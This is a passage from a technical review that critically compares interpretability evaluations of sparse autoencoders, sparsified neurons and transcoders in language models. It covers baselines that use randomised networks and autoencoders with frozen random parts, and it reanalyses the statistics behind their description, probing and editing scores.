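| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | none available |

On Gemma, sparsifying the neurons raised their score by 0.062, closing 86% of the 0.072 gap to the SAE and 78% of the larger gap to the transcoder. On Llama, it raised their score by 0.056, closing 85% of the 0.066 gap to the SAE.

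Ye and colleagues attach an error of about ±0.27 to most of the scores and define it as twice the standard error of the mean. If so, the differences between all the rows, including the untrained network, could be due to chance. But that definition can't be right if each score is an average over 1,000 units, the benchmark's default. The standard error would then be the standard deviation of the units' scores divided by about 32, so a standard error of 0.137 would require a standard deviation of 4.3, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1.

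The errors can hardly reflect variation between repeated runs either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same test five times on one SAE with different random draws, and the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.004. The published errors look more like twice the standard deviation of individual units' scores. A standard deviation of 0.137 is about two answers out of fourteen, which is a plausible spread. The standard error of each average would then be about 0.004, which matches Chanin's reruns.

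Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by 0.016 before the difference is reliable. The gain from sparsifying is more than three times that threshold on both models. The remaining gap of 0.010 between sparsified neurons and SAE latents is too small to be reliable on either model alone. The SAE was ahead by the same amount on both models, which is slightly better evidence of a real advantage, but the advantage would still be small.

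### How much of the gain comes from the rule

The split of the gap into 85% from the activation rule and 15% from the directions depends on the order of the changes. Ye and colleagues changed the rule first and then the directions. If they had first replaced the neurons with learned directions that had no threshold, the directions might have accounted for a different share. In the 2023 forum post on Pythia-70M, latents without their bias were nearly useless for predicting activations on random text. With the directions changed first, they might have made no difference until they had a threshold, and the whole gap would then have been attributed to the rule.

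Sparsifying also changes the test, because a dense neuron is almost always active somewhere in a random passage, while a neuron active on 0.1% of tokens seldom is. If all ten random passages are inactive, a scorer that always answers "inactive" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 0.71, which is as high as the score of Gemma's dense neurons. Ye and colleagues say that exactly two of the 14 passages are active, which would make the figure 0.86. Some of the gain could therefore come from easier passages rather than better descriptions.

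A control experiment by Chanin suggests that sparsity alone does not explain the scores of trained SAE latents. In an SAE on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin replaced the learned weights with random ones and chose a threshold that kept L0 at about 125, so the random units were as sparse as the trained latents. The random units scored 0.694 and the trained latents 0.790.

If the same holds inside the MLP, directions still matter, and the gap closes because neurons already have good directions that a dense rule hides. The sparsified neurons' 0.772 is much closer to the trained latents than to Chanin's random units, though the comparison is loose because those units read from a different part of the network. A direct test would rotate the MLP's neuron activations at random and then keep the ten largest coordinates on each token. The untrained network in Ye and colleagues' table cannot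 replace this control because its neurons are dense.

Sparsifying doesn't improve the score much in every model. Ye and colleagues also tried the top-10 rule on seven Pythia models, an older family of language models. The score rose from 0.727 to 0.766 in the smallest, but changes in the other six ranged from −0.003 to +0.008. Pythia's MLPs are not gated, so their neurons take a positive value only when a single projection is positive. The neurons may therefore have already been fairly sparse, which would limit the rule's effect, but Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

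### Two hundred units rated by hand

Ye and colleagues also drew 50 units at random from each of four bases in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. One of the researchers looked at the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing which basis the unit came from, and sorted the units into three groups. A unit was "superficial" if it followed a particular word or kind of character, and "conceptual" if it followed a topic or another idea that spans several tokens. The rest were uninterpretable. The sparsified neurons included a superficial one for "the" and a conceptual one for recipes.

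| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, top 10 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The annotator found a pattern in 28% of dense neurons, 36% of sparsified neurons, 30% of SAE latents and 54% of transcoder latents. With 50 units of each kind, the difference between any two of these shares has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The ratings therefore don't show that SAE latents rank above neurons, though a moderate difference is still possible. The transcoder's lead over the dense neurons and the SAE is probably real, but most of it comes from superficial units.

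These ratings are weak evidence about the effect of the activation rule. A neuron's strongest activations are the most likely to survive sparsification, so its ten top texts will usually be nearly the same with and without the rule. Those texts also leave out the weaker activations, where a polysemantic neuron is hardest to interpret.

The annotator could not interpret 70% of the SAE latents, although SAE latents averaged an accuracy of 0.782 on the automated test. That is not far above the 0.71 that always answering "inactive" would score, so it is compatible with many latents having no clear pattern. The annotator may also have been strict, and there was no second annotator to compare with.

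In another exercise, an annotator practised on labelled examples and then guessed which basis each unit came from. The guesses were right for 86% of the neurons, but only 28% of the sparsified neurons, 13% of the SAE latents and 18% of the transcoder latents, where chance would be 25%. The annotator reported recognising neurons by the size and variability of the activations shown with the text, not by what the text was about, and removing the weak activations removed this clue.

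Ye and colleagues infer that the sparsified neurons and the two kinds of latent are much alike. The low figures suggest that the annotator couldn't tell them apart. But they average only 20%, so the annotator may have answered "neuron" too readily, which would have inflated the 86%. Units that look alike to a reader can also have different directions. In a separate comparison, most of the transcoder's latents had no close counterpart among the neurons.

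### Why the two studies disagree

Paulo and colleagues found a detection gap of 0.26 between sparsified neurons and latents trained on the MLP's output, while Ye and colleagues found a gap of 0.010. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference between these gaps, though the choice of layer might contribute.

The number of neurons kept probably explains little. Halving it three times, from 256 to 32, raised Paulo and colleagues' medians by at most 0.03. Going from 32 to 10 is fewer than two more halvings, so at the same rate it would add less than 0.02. Paulo and colleagues' SAEs were also wider, with 262,000 latents for Llama against Ye and colleagues' 32,000. But on Gemma 2 9B, an SAE with 16,000 latents scored only 0.03 to 0.04 below one with 131,000.

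In Ye and colleagues' Gemma layer, the average sparsified neuron was active less often than the average SAE latent, on 0.11% of tokens against about 0.6% with L0 near 100. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison on Llama, the neurons were active more often than the latents, on 0.22% of tokens against at most about 0.02%. Random inactive passages are an easier test for rare units, so they favoured neurons in the first study and latents in the second. The effect is modest at these frequencies. By the formula for balanced accuracy given earlier, a description that covers every active passage and as many inactive ones would lower the Llama neurons' score by about three points more than the latents'.

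The way the tests sample and count passages could matter far more. Take again the invented neuron whose description, "legal citations", covers 60% of its active passages and 95% of its top ones. Suppose that legal citations activate it twice as strongly as recipes. If we draw passages in proportion to activation, 75% will be legal citations. Of the four active passages in the SAEBench test, the description then covers $2(0.95) + 2(0.75) = 3.4$ on average. If the ten random passages are inactive and the scorer rejects 95% of them, the neuron's score is

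$$\frac{3.4 + 9.5}{14} \approx 0.921 .$$

The invented latent, whose description covers 90% of its active passages at every level, scores

$$\frac{3.6 + 9.5}{14} \approx 0.936 .$$

When passages came equally from all levels and the score was balanced accuracy, as in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the neuron scored 0.775 and the latent 0.925, a gap of 0.150. Under SAEBench, the gap between the same two units, with the same descriptions, is 0.014. Active passages make up 4/14 of the SAEBench score instead of half, which alone would reduce the gap to 0.086. The rest of the reduction comes from favoring strong activations.

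The example is artificial, but there is direct evidence that sampling matters in this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski used another measure on Gemma 3 4B and found that neurons did about as well as transcoder latents on their top activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range. The choice of model may add to the effect, since Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o as explainer and scorer, while Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, which may handle neurons with several meanings less well.

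If weak activations are mere interference, the top-k rule has already removed most of them, and the description should cover whatever remains. Paulo and colleagues' sampling is fairer on this point. Neurons do much worse under it, though part of the gap may arise because each unit is allowed only one description.

### What the sparsified neurons leave out

Neurons appeal to researchers partly because they belong to the model and account for its computation exactly. Sparsified neurons account for rather little of it. If $y$ is the MLP's output, $\bar y$ its average and $\hat y$ the version rebuilt from the chosen units, the explained variance is

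$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar y\rVert_2^2},$$

with both sums over many tokens. Dense neurons score 1 by definition. With ten neurons per token, Ye and colleagues measured 0.160 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.238 on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs reached 0.699 and 0.594, and Gemma's transcoder 0.637.

This comparison disadvantages the neurons, because only ten were active per token, compared with about 100 latents in Gemma's SAE. Keeping more neurons would be fairer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend about 50, but the description scores fell as Ye and colleagues kept more. Sparsifying Gemma's neurons raises their score from 0.710 to 0.772 but reduces the share they explain from 100% to 16%, so the higher-scoring neurons no longer give an exact account of the computation.

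The discarded activations also contain information about the text. In a test that predicts labelled properties such as sentiment or profession from a few units, sparsifying lowered accuracy from 0.827 to 0.768 on Gemma and from 0.876 to 0.832 on Llama. Dense neurons from an untrained network scored slightly higher than the sparsified ones, at 0.798 on Gemma and 0.837 on Llama.

A sparsified neuron is therefore not quite one of the model's own units. It has the original neuron's input weights and output vector, but the model's later layers receive the contributions of all 9,216 neurons, not just the ten largest. Even an accurate description of a sparsified neuron covers only when the neuron is among the strongest in its layer, though it may contribute weakly to the output on most tokens. SAE latents also leave out part of the output, and the model doesn't compute with them at all.

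Poor reconstruction matters less when tracing a single behaviour, because a small set of neurons may be enough. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons did as well as circuits made of SAE latents at the same sparsity. Training the network with a top-k rule from the start also avoids the reconstruction error. Later layers then receive only the surviving activations, so the model itself computes with the sparse neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average description score of 0.866 for neurons in a model trained this way, against 0.667 for dense neurons in a model of the same width.

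## Autoencoders trained on untrained language models

Researchers can also randomise the language model's weights, then train and score an SAE in the usual way. A model with random weights has learned nothing about text, so description scores should fall if they measure what a model has learned. If they stay high, something other than the language model's learning can produce them. This null model is stricter than random directions because the SAE still learns directions and thresholds that fit the activations.

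Adebayo and colleagues (2018) set the precedent in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), such maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. The second paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

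A correction removes that kind of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes it from a harder case, in which an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. For example, a classifier that uses the activations of a random language model can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. This result is not a statistical fluke, but it isn't evidence that the network computes sentiment.

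### Five versions of each model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the test on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at "step 0", with its original random weights from before training
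- a re-randomised model, with new weights drawn from normal distributions that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer) and the trained matrix that produces the predictions
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

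In the control, two occurrences of the same word, such as "record", start from unrelated vectors, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text. Descriptions of the control's latents should therefore do no better than chance.

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, kept only the 32 largest latent activations on each token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them by fuzzing. They report the score as an AUROC, the probability that a random correct item ranks above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

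In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap was narrower in larger models. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. The results were broadly the same across five random seeds on the smallest model, and with ten times as much training text on two of the models.

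Heap and colleagues also published examples of latents, two drawn at random from each layer they studied. The table averages the two latents at each of five layers of the largest model. The randomised version in the table is the one that keeps the trained embeddings. Low entropy means that a latent responds to one or very few tokens.

| Layer | Trained: fuzzing | Trained: entropy | Randomised: fuzzing | Randomised: entropy | Control: fuzzing | Control: entropy |
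|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Over these layers, the fuzzing scores average 0.92 for the trained model and 0.83 for the randomised one, both far above the control's 0.51. With ten latents of each kind, the difference between the trained and randomised averages has a margin of error of about 0.1, which is too wide to confirm or rule out a modest advantage for the trained model.

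The scores were also insensitive to how well the SAE worked. On the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token was clearly distinguishable from the full-sized SAEs by its reconstructions, but its descriptions scored about as well as theirs.

### Latents tied to single tokens

Heap and colleagues had expected the two kinds of network to yield different latents, and they used entropy to test this. Take a latent's top examples, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

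$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

If all the activation falls on one token, $H = 0$. If it is spread equally over four tokens, $H = \log 4$. (The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are probably rescaled.)

In the trained models, entropy rises from layer to layer, which fits the expectation that later layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In the randomised models, it tends to stay low at every depth, so their latents respond to only one or a few tokens. For example, one latent in layer 16 of the randomised model in the table was active on "record" and had an entropy of 0.001. Its description was about the word "record" and scored 0.97.

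A latent is a better candidate for an abstract feature if it responds to many different tokens and a description can still predict its activity. High entropy alone is not enough, because the control's latents have high entropy in every layer but follow no pattern in the text. Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against score for individual latents and found some that met both conditions in the trained model. In the randomised versions, scores fell as the range of tokens widened.

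The average score does not show this difference because fuzzing does not reward abstraction. A latent in layer 20 of the trained model was active on the surnames in "Lena Dunham", "Angelina Jolie" and "Olivia Colman". All five of its published examples are about actresses, but its description, which mentions only parts of surnames, still scored 0.90. If the incorrect items mark ordinary words, a scorer can reject them without knowing whose surnames activate the latent. A description of the more abstract pattern could have scored at most 0.10 higher.

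The opposite also happens, when the explainer gives a latent a meaning that it probably doesn't have. In the randomised model, the description of a latent for the word "hand" is about body parts and objects held in the hand, and it scored 0.92 even though three of the latent's five examples contain the phrase "on the other hand".

### Why a random network has describable latents

Token identity unsurprisingly survives in a random network, since every occurrence of a word such as "record" starts from the same embedding. Random layers scramble that vector in the same way each time, apart from what they mix in from the surrounding words. The activation vectors for "record" therefore stay close together, and an SAE can devote a latent to them.

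The largest model's SAE has plenty of latents for this. It has 64 for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions, or 262,144 in total, which is about five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary. The smallest model's SAE has 32,768, fewer than one per token. This could be why the randomised versions did worse in small models, but one of the checks is evidence against that explanation. On the model with 160 million weights, Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents from 16 to 128 times the number of dimensions, or from about 12,000 to 98,000. The scores hardly changed, even though that range includes the size of the vocabulary.

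Heap and colleagues consider two more general causes. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an embedding $x$ is a sum of a few active features, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the features and is mostly zero, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

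$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the list $z$ is unchanged, so it is just as sparse. In the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, stretching the plane horizontally changes the arrows' angles and lengths, but a point with one active feature still lies along one of them.

This simple argument doesn't hold with a nonlinearity, so Heap and colleagues tested that case experimentally. They squeezed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the points through a small random MLP with ReLU. The points lay along three arms before the MLP and still lay along arms afterwards, but with fewer points in between, as if the MLP had sharpened the structure.

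That suggests the other possible cause, that random layers add sparse structure of their own. In a larger simulation, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on data in which 512 features shared 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and on normally distributed noise with the same mean and variance. They measured how sparse the latents could be at a given quality of reconstruction. Before the data passed through a random MLP, the set with real features allowed much sparser latents than the noise. Afterward, the difference almost disappeared, evidently because the MLP had made even the noise easy to describe sparsely. A random MLP also made word vectors from a standard collection easier to describe sparsely.

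They leave open which cause matters more, but their noise control shows that sparsity added by the layers can't alone explain the description scores. The control's embeddings are independent of the text, so no later layer, trained or random, can recover which words were there. No description of the text can therefore predict whatever sparse structure the layers create from that noise. Added sparsity may help explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of random networks well, but good descriptions also require those activations to retain information about the text.

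The control removes token identity along with everything else, so it provides only a lower baseline. Trained and untrained networks both score far above it, but this shows only that both carry some information about the words. A more informative comparison would keep the identity of the current token and remove everything the model computes from context.

### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

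Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had tried a random network two years earlier, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. For comparison, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which changed the positions of the weights but kept their values.

Heap and colleagues cite this as a study in which description scores distinguished trained from random networks. But the appendix of *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that when the language model Claude 2 wrote descriptions and predicted activations from them, the latents of the shuffled network had the higher median score.

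These latents formed two groups. Bricken and colleagues call a latent "single token" if the same token has the largest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The shuffled network had more such latents than the trained one, for tokens such as "span", "file" and the full stop, and these latents responded to the same token even when only weakly active. A description such as "the token 'span'" therefore fits them almost perfectly. The test may also have favoured them because a third of its examples showed a latent's top tokens in other contexts. A latent for every "span" is still active in those examples, but a latent for "the" in mathematical writing should be inactive in most of them, which the scorer has to infer.

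Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher. The shuffled network's scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. Many of these were active on arbitrary-looking parts of computer code or mathematical typesetting, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for them. So the scores did reflect learning once the single-token latents were separated out. The overall median gave the opposite impression because the two networks had different proportions of single-token latents.

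People rated the trained network's latents higher, but up to 3 of the 14 possible points depended on how a latent affected the model's predictions, and the shuffled latents scored zero on that part.

An automated test of the same effects separated the networks much more clearly. For each latent, Claude saw the description and 100 possible next tokens, half from those the latent makes most likely and half random, and judged which ones the latent would promote. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.50, or chance, for the shuffled network's latents.

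This test can detect learning because SAE training never uses the weights after the MLP's activations. A description based largely on when a latent is active can predict the latent's effect only if the network connects that effect to the inputs that activate the latent. A shuffled network has no such connection, so even a good description of the inputs can't predict the effect.

### Concepts that no single token reveals

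Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with SAEBench. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of the Pythia model with a billion weights, once on the finished model and once on its step-0 version. On detection-based description scores, the finished model was only slightly ahead. Two tests that use labelled concepts showed a much larger gap:

- *Sparse probing* is the test from the previous section that predicts labelled properties of a text from a few units.
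- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. It switches off the latents related to gender and measures how far the classifier improves on balanced data.

Latents from the random model did about as badly on these tests as the residual stream's coordinates, or worse. We would expect this if the latents mostly activate on single tokens. No single word appears in every biography of a nurse and only in those biographies, so a latent that activates on one word detects nurses poorly.

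The random model does contain much of the relevant information. A classifier using the whole residual stream reached 84% accuracy on the random model and 94% on the trained one. A random network's activations, averaged over a passage, roughly record which words occurred, which is often enough to tell French from German or a camera review from a book review. Training seems to have gathered such information into directions that an SAE can isolate.

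One measure, *targeted probe perturbation*, favoured the random model. It switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues advise against reading much into the result, because the random model's classifiers start from a lower accuracy and the score measures changes from that starting point. The same caution partly applies to spurious correlation removal, which also measures changes in accuracy within one model.

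Board games offer a cleaner case because the properties that good latents should match are known in advance, such as the presence of a knight on F3. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied language models trained on records of chess and Othello games. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs in that study extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained models than from random ones.

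Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare and closely tied to words, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. Chess also differs because the latest move in a game record isn't enough to determine whether a knight is still on f3. The network has to combine many earlier moves, which random layers haven't been trained to do. Random networks therefore do badly when a test depends on a result the network must compute, and much better when the identity of the current token is enough.

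### What similar scores imply

Suppose that 80% of latents score above some threshold in both a trained network and a random one. Then a latent's score passing the threshold is no evidence that training produced that latent. If the figures were 85% for the trained network and 80% for the random one, a pass would be very weak evidence. Therefore, as Heap and colleagues conclude, a high average score does not establish that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

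The descriptions can still be true. A latent of a random network that is active only on "record" does detect the word "record". Some high-scoring descriptions are wrong, but this happens in trained networks too. One latent in the trained model was active in names such as "Kreber" and "Kreiger", but its description, which scored 0.96, mentions words starting with "Re" that indicate repetition or renewal. In the randomised model, a latent active on the end of "haunted" and "undaunted" has a description about the token "ol", which scored 0.93. These are failures of the explainer and the scorer, and randomising the network is not the way to detect them.

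Latents from trained and random networks can have the same average interpretability score and still differ. The entropy results and the tests with labelled concepts both indicate that the trained models' latents cover more complex patterns.

The important comparison for the dispute about bases is between latents and a network's existing coordinates. In the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, the latents of both models, including the random one, had much better description scores than the residual stream's coordinates. The choice of directions therefore affects the score even when the network has learned nothing. An SAE can produce an interpretable basis by fitting directions to individual words, in which case its advantage over the coordinates comes from the basis and not from anything the model learned.

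It therefore matters which latents account for a lead over neurons. In Ye and colleagues' hand ratings, most of the transcoder's lead over dense neurons came from units that followed a particular word or kind of character. Many of those units could probably have come from an untrained network. Bricken and colleagues found a lead among latents not tied to a single token. This is better evidence of learned structure, because the shuffled network's latents did not share that lead.

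## Autoencoders whose parts are fixed at random

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. If the SAE scores just as well with that part random, the score is not evidence that training found good values for it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms.

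### Three partly random autoencoders

An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of partly random SAE:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, so only the encoder can learn.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns as usual.
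- The *frozen encoder* has random directions that never change, so random projections determine when its latents are active. Only the decoder can learn.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The table gives their results for one of the Gemma layers. These SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, here an average of 160 per token.

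| SAE | Description score | Probing with one latent | Causal editing | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.785 |
| Frozen decoder | not stated | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.570 |
| Frozen encoder | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.475 |

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, with random directions drawn to match the covariance of the model's activations, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder. They don't say which variant scored 0.87, and the only average they give in the text is 0.88, for the soft-frozen decoder.

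No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder does well at probing but scores only 0.554 in editing, and the soft-frozen decoder, which does well at editing, scores only 0.659 in probing. Taking the best baseline for each test therefore makes SAEs with random parts look more capable than any one of them is.

### What the description score measures

To compute the description scores, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 latents at random from each SAE, leaving out those active on fewer than one token in a million. GPT-4o mini described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most, then used the description to classify 50 passages where the latent was active and 50 where it was not. The score is the share of passages classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

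This test depends only on when a latent is active, not on its decoder direction. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn when its latents should be active, so a high score for such an SAE doesn't mean that random latents are easy to describe.

The frozen encoder does randomise that part. It is also close to the control missing from the comparisons of sparsified neurons and latents, because its directions are random but its L0 and scoring procedure match the trained SAE's. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90, so learned directions did much better than random ones on this test. The random weights in Chanin's control experiment also scored well below the trained ones.

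Still, 30% is a lot for untrained directions. With 160 of 73,728 latents active per token, the average latent is active on only about 0.2% of tokens. In the earlier example with 1,000 clusters, a random direction active that rarely would be active on only a few kinds of passage. So some random latents should have fairly accurate descriptions, even if the model makes no special use of their directions.

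Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in such a large dictionary, some latents will match a concept by chance, and that this also helps to explain the description scores. Chance matches can explain why the best random latents look meaningful, but not why latents drawn at random average 0.88, because a few matches would barely raise the average. The soft-frozen SAE must have learned something that makes its typical latent easy to describe, most likely in its encoder.

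### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A cosine of 0.8 is a looser restriction than it sounds, because it allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. How close can that bring it to a direction that would be useful for the SAE to learn?

The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so the projection of a random unit vector onto a given target direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48 \approx 0.021$. The largest of 73,728 such projections is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, so the nearest starting direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with the target. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses the same kind of calculation to predict how closely random dictionaries match, and its predictions are within 0.03% of measured values.

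If we now turn that nearest direction straight towards the target by the permitted 37 degrees, their cosine becomes

$$0.09 \times 0.8 + \sqrt{1 - 0.09^2} \times 0.6 \approx 0.67 .$$

The head start of 0.09 hardly matters, because a direction that starts exactly perpendicular to the target can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Every soft-frozen direction can have the form $0.8u + 0.6v$, where $u$ is its random start and $v$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $u$. If the target is perpendicular to $u$, then $v$ can be the target itself, and $u$ is nearly perpendicular to almost anything the model is likely to represent.

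Korznikov and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same geometry. They show that the chance of any starting direction having a cosine of 0.8 or more with an arbitrary target is less than $10^{-315}$. They infer that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining random directions that it has adjusted only slightly. The bound rules out a close match between a decoder direction and an arbitrary feature. But a cosine of 0.67 is 32 standard deviations above the expected value for a random direction, so the bound still allows a great deal of learning.

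They also tried tighter limits. In the table, the angle and the best possible cosine follow from the calculation above, and the other columns are their measurements.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest turn | Best possible cosine with a target | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
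| 0.95 | 18° | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress how little the probing and editing scores fall, and take this as evidence that the scores can't be used to establish meaningful learning. But even the tightest limit allows a cosine of 0.40, more than four times the value expected by chance.

The calculation shows only what the SAE could learn. To see what it did learn, we can compare it with a decoder that can't turn at all. With the same uniformly random starting directions, the frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance, the soft-frozen one 78.5% and the fully trained one 85.2%. Allowing a turn of 37 degrees therefore closed 84% of the gap between the frozen and fully trained decoders.

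Reaching 43% may require hardly any learning. Suppose we project an activation vector onto all 73,728 random directions, keep the 160 largest projections, and add up those directions in proportion to their projections. The squares of the 160 projections add up to about $S = 0.69$ times the squared length of the vector. The chosen directions also add components unrelated to the vector, so even with the best overall scale the sum explains only $S/(1+S) \approx 41\%$ of the squared length. This would work equally well on activations with no structure. The frozen decoder does barely better than this. The soft-frozen decoder does far better, which suggests that its directions turned much of the way they were allowed to.

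The soft-frozen decoder was meant to test whether ordinary SAE training is "lazy", meaning that it succeeds with very small changes to its random starting point. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had changed little. After 10%, their cosines with the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. But as we saw, a cosine of 0.8 can mean that a direction has learned a lot. Directions may also keep changing after reconstruction has mostly stopped improving. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that reconstruction settles before the learned directions become reproducible.

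### Probing and editing

Sparse probing with one latent uses whichever latent best separates the two groups of texts. Guessing scores 0.5. The frozen encoder scored 0.638 because the best of tens of thousands of random latents is likely to be moderately related to the concept. Chance matches explain this result well because the test picks the best latent instead of averaging over typical ones.

The trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder, 0.721 against 0.692, is small compared with the variation between runs, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.014 over three random seeds. Chanin estimates that even when the SAE stays the same, two single runs of the probing test must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. But failing to establish a difference with three seeds doesn't show that the SAEs are equally good. Across the three layers, two kinds of SAE and five partly random variants,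 the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons. With five latents instead of one, it reached 0.849 in the layer from the table, against 0.797 for the best baseline, which made about a third more errors.

The editing test measures whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, the researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". A learned mask determines which latents to replace. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

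An edit that does nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The trained SAE's 0.720 improves on that by 0.22, and the frozen decoder's 0.554 by 0.054, about a quarter as much. All the SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.52 in the other Gemma layer, and between 0.48 and 0.54 in Llama. We can learn little from the similarity of these scores, because none of the SAEs, including the trained ones, edited facts much better than doing nothing would.

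The soft-frozen decoder was the only variant that showed no significant difference from the trained SAE in any of its six editing comparisons. The trained SAE was significantly better in 20 of the 24 comparisons with a completely frozen encoder or decoder. The mask can combine many latents, so an edit can succeed even if no single latent represents a fact.

Some other tests distinguish random from trained parts more clearly. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from an image network's activations, then separately removed its closest match in another SAE, and compared the effects on the network's output. Between 12% and 70% of matches between trained SAEs passed this test, depending on the network, layer and SAE size. No matches passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder. This was almost inevitable, because passing requires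 the two latents to add nearly the same vector.

Labelled concepts give a more direct test of when latents are active. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activated their latents, and found that the difference wasn't always clear. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also studied CLIP, but matched latents to labels for birds and everyday objects. The matching scores were much lower for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Another measure, CKNNA, ranked the untrained SAE above the trained ones, so whether random weights look good depends on the test.

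### Recovering features known in advance

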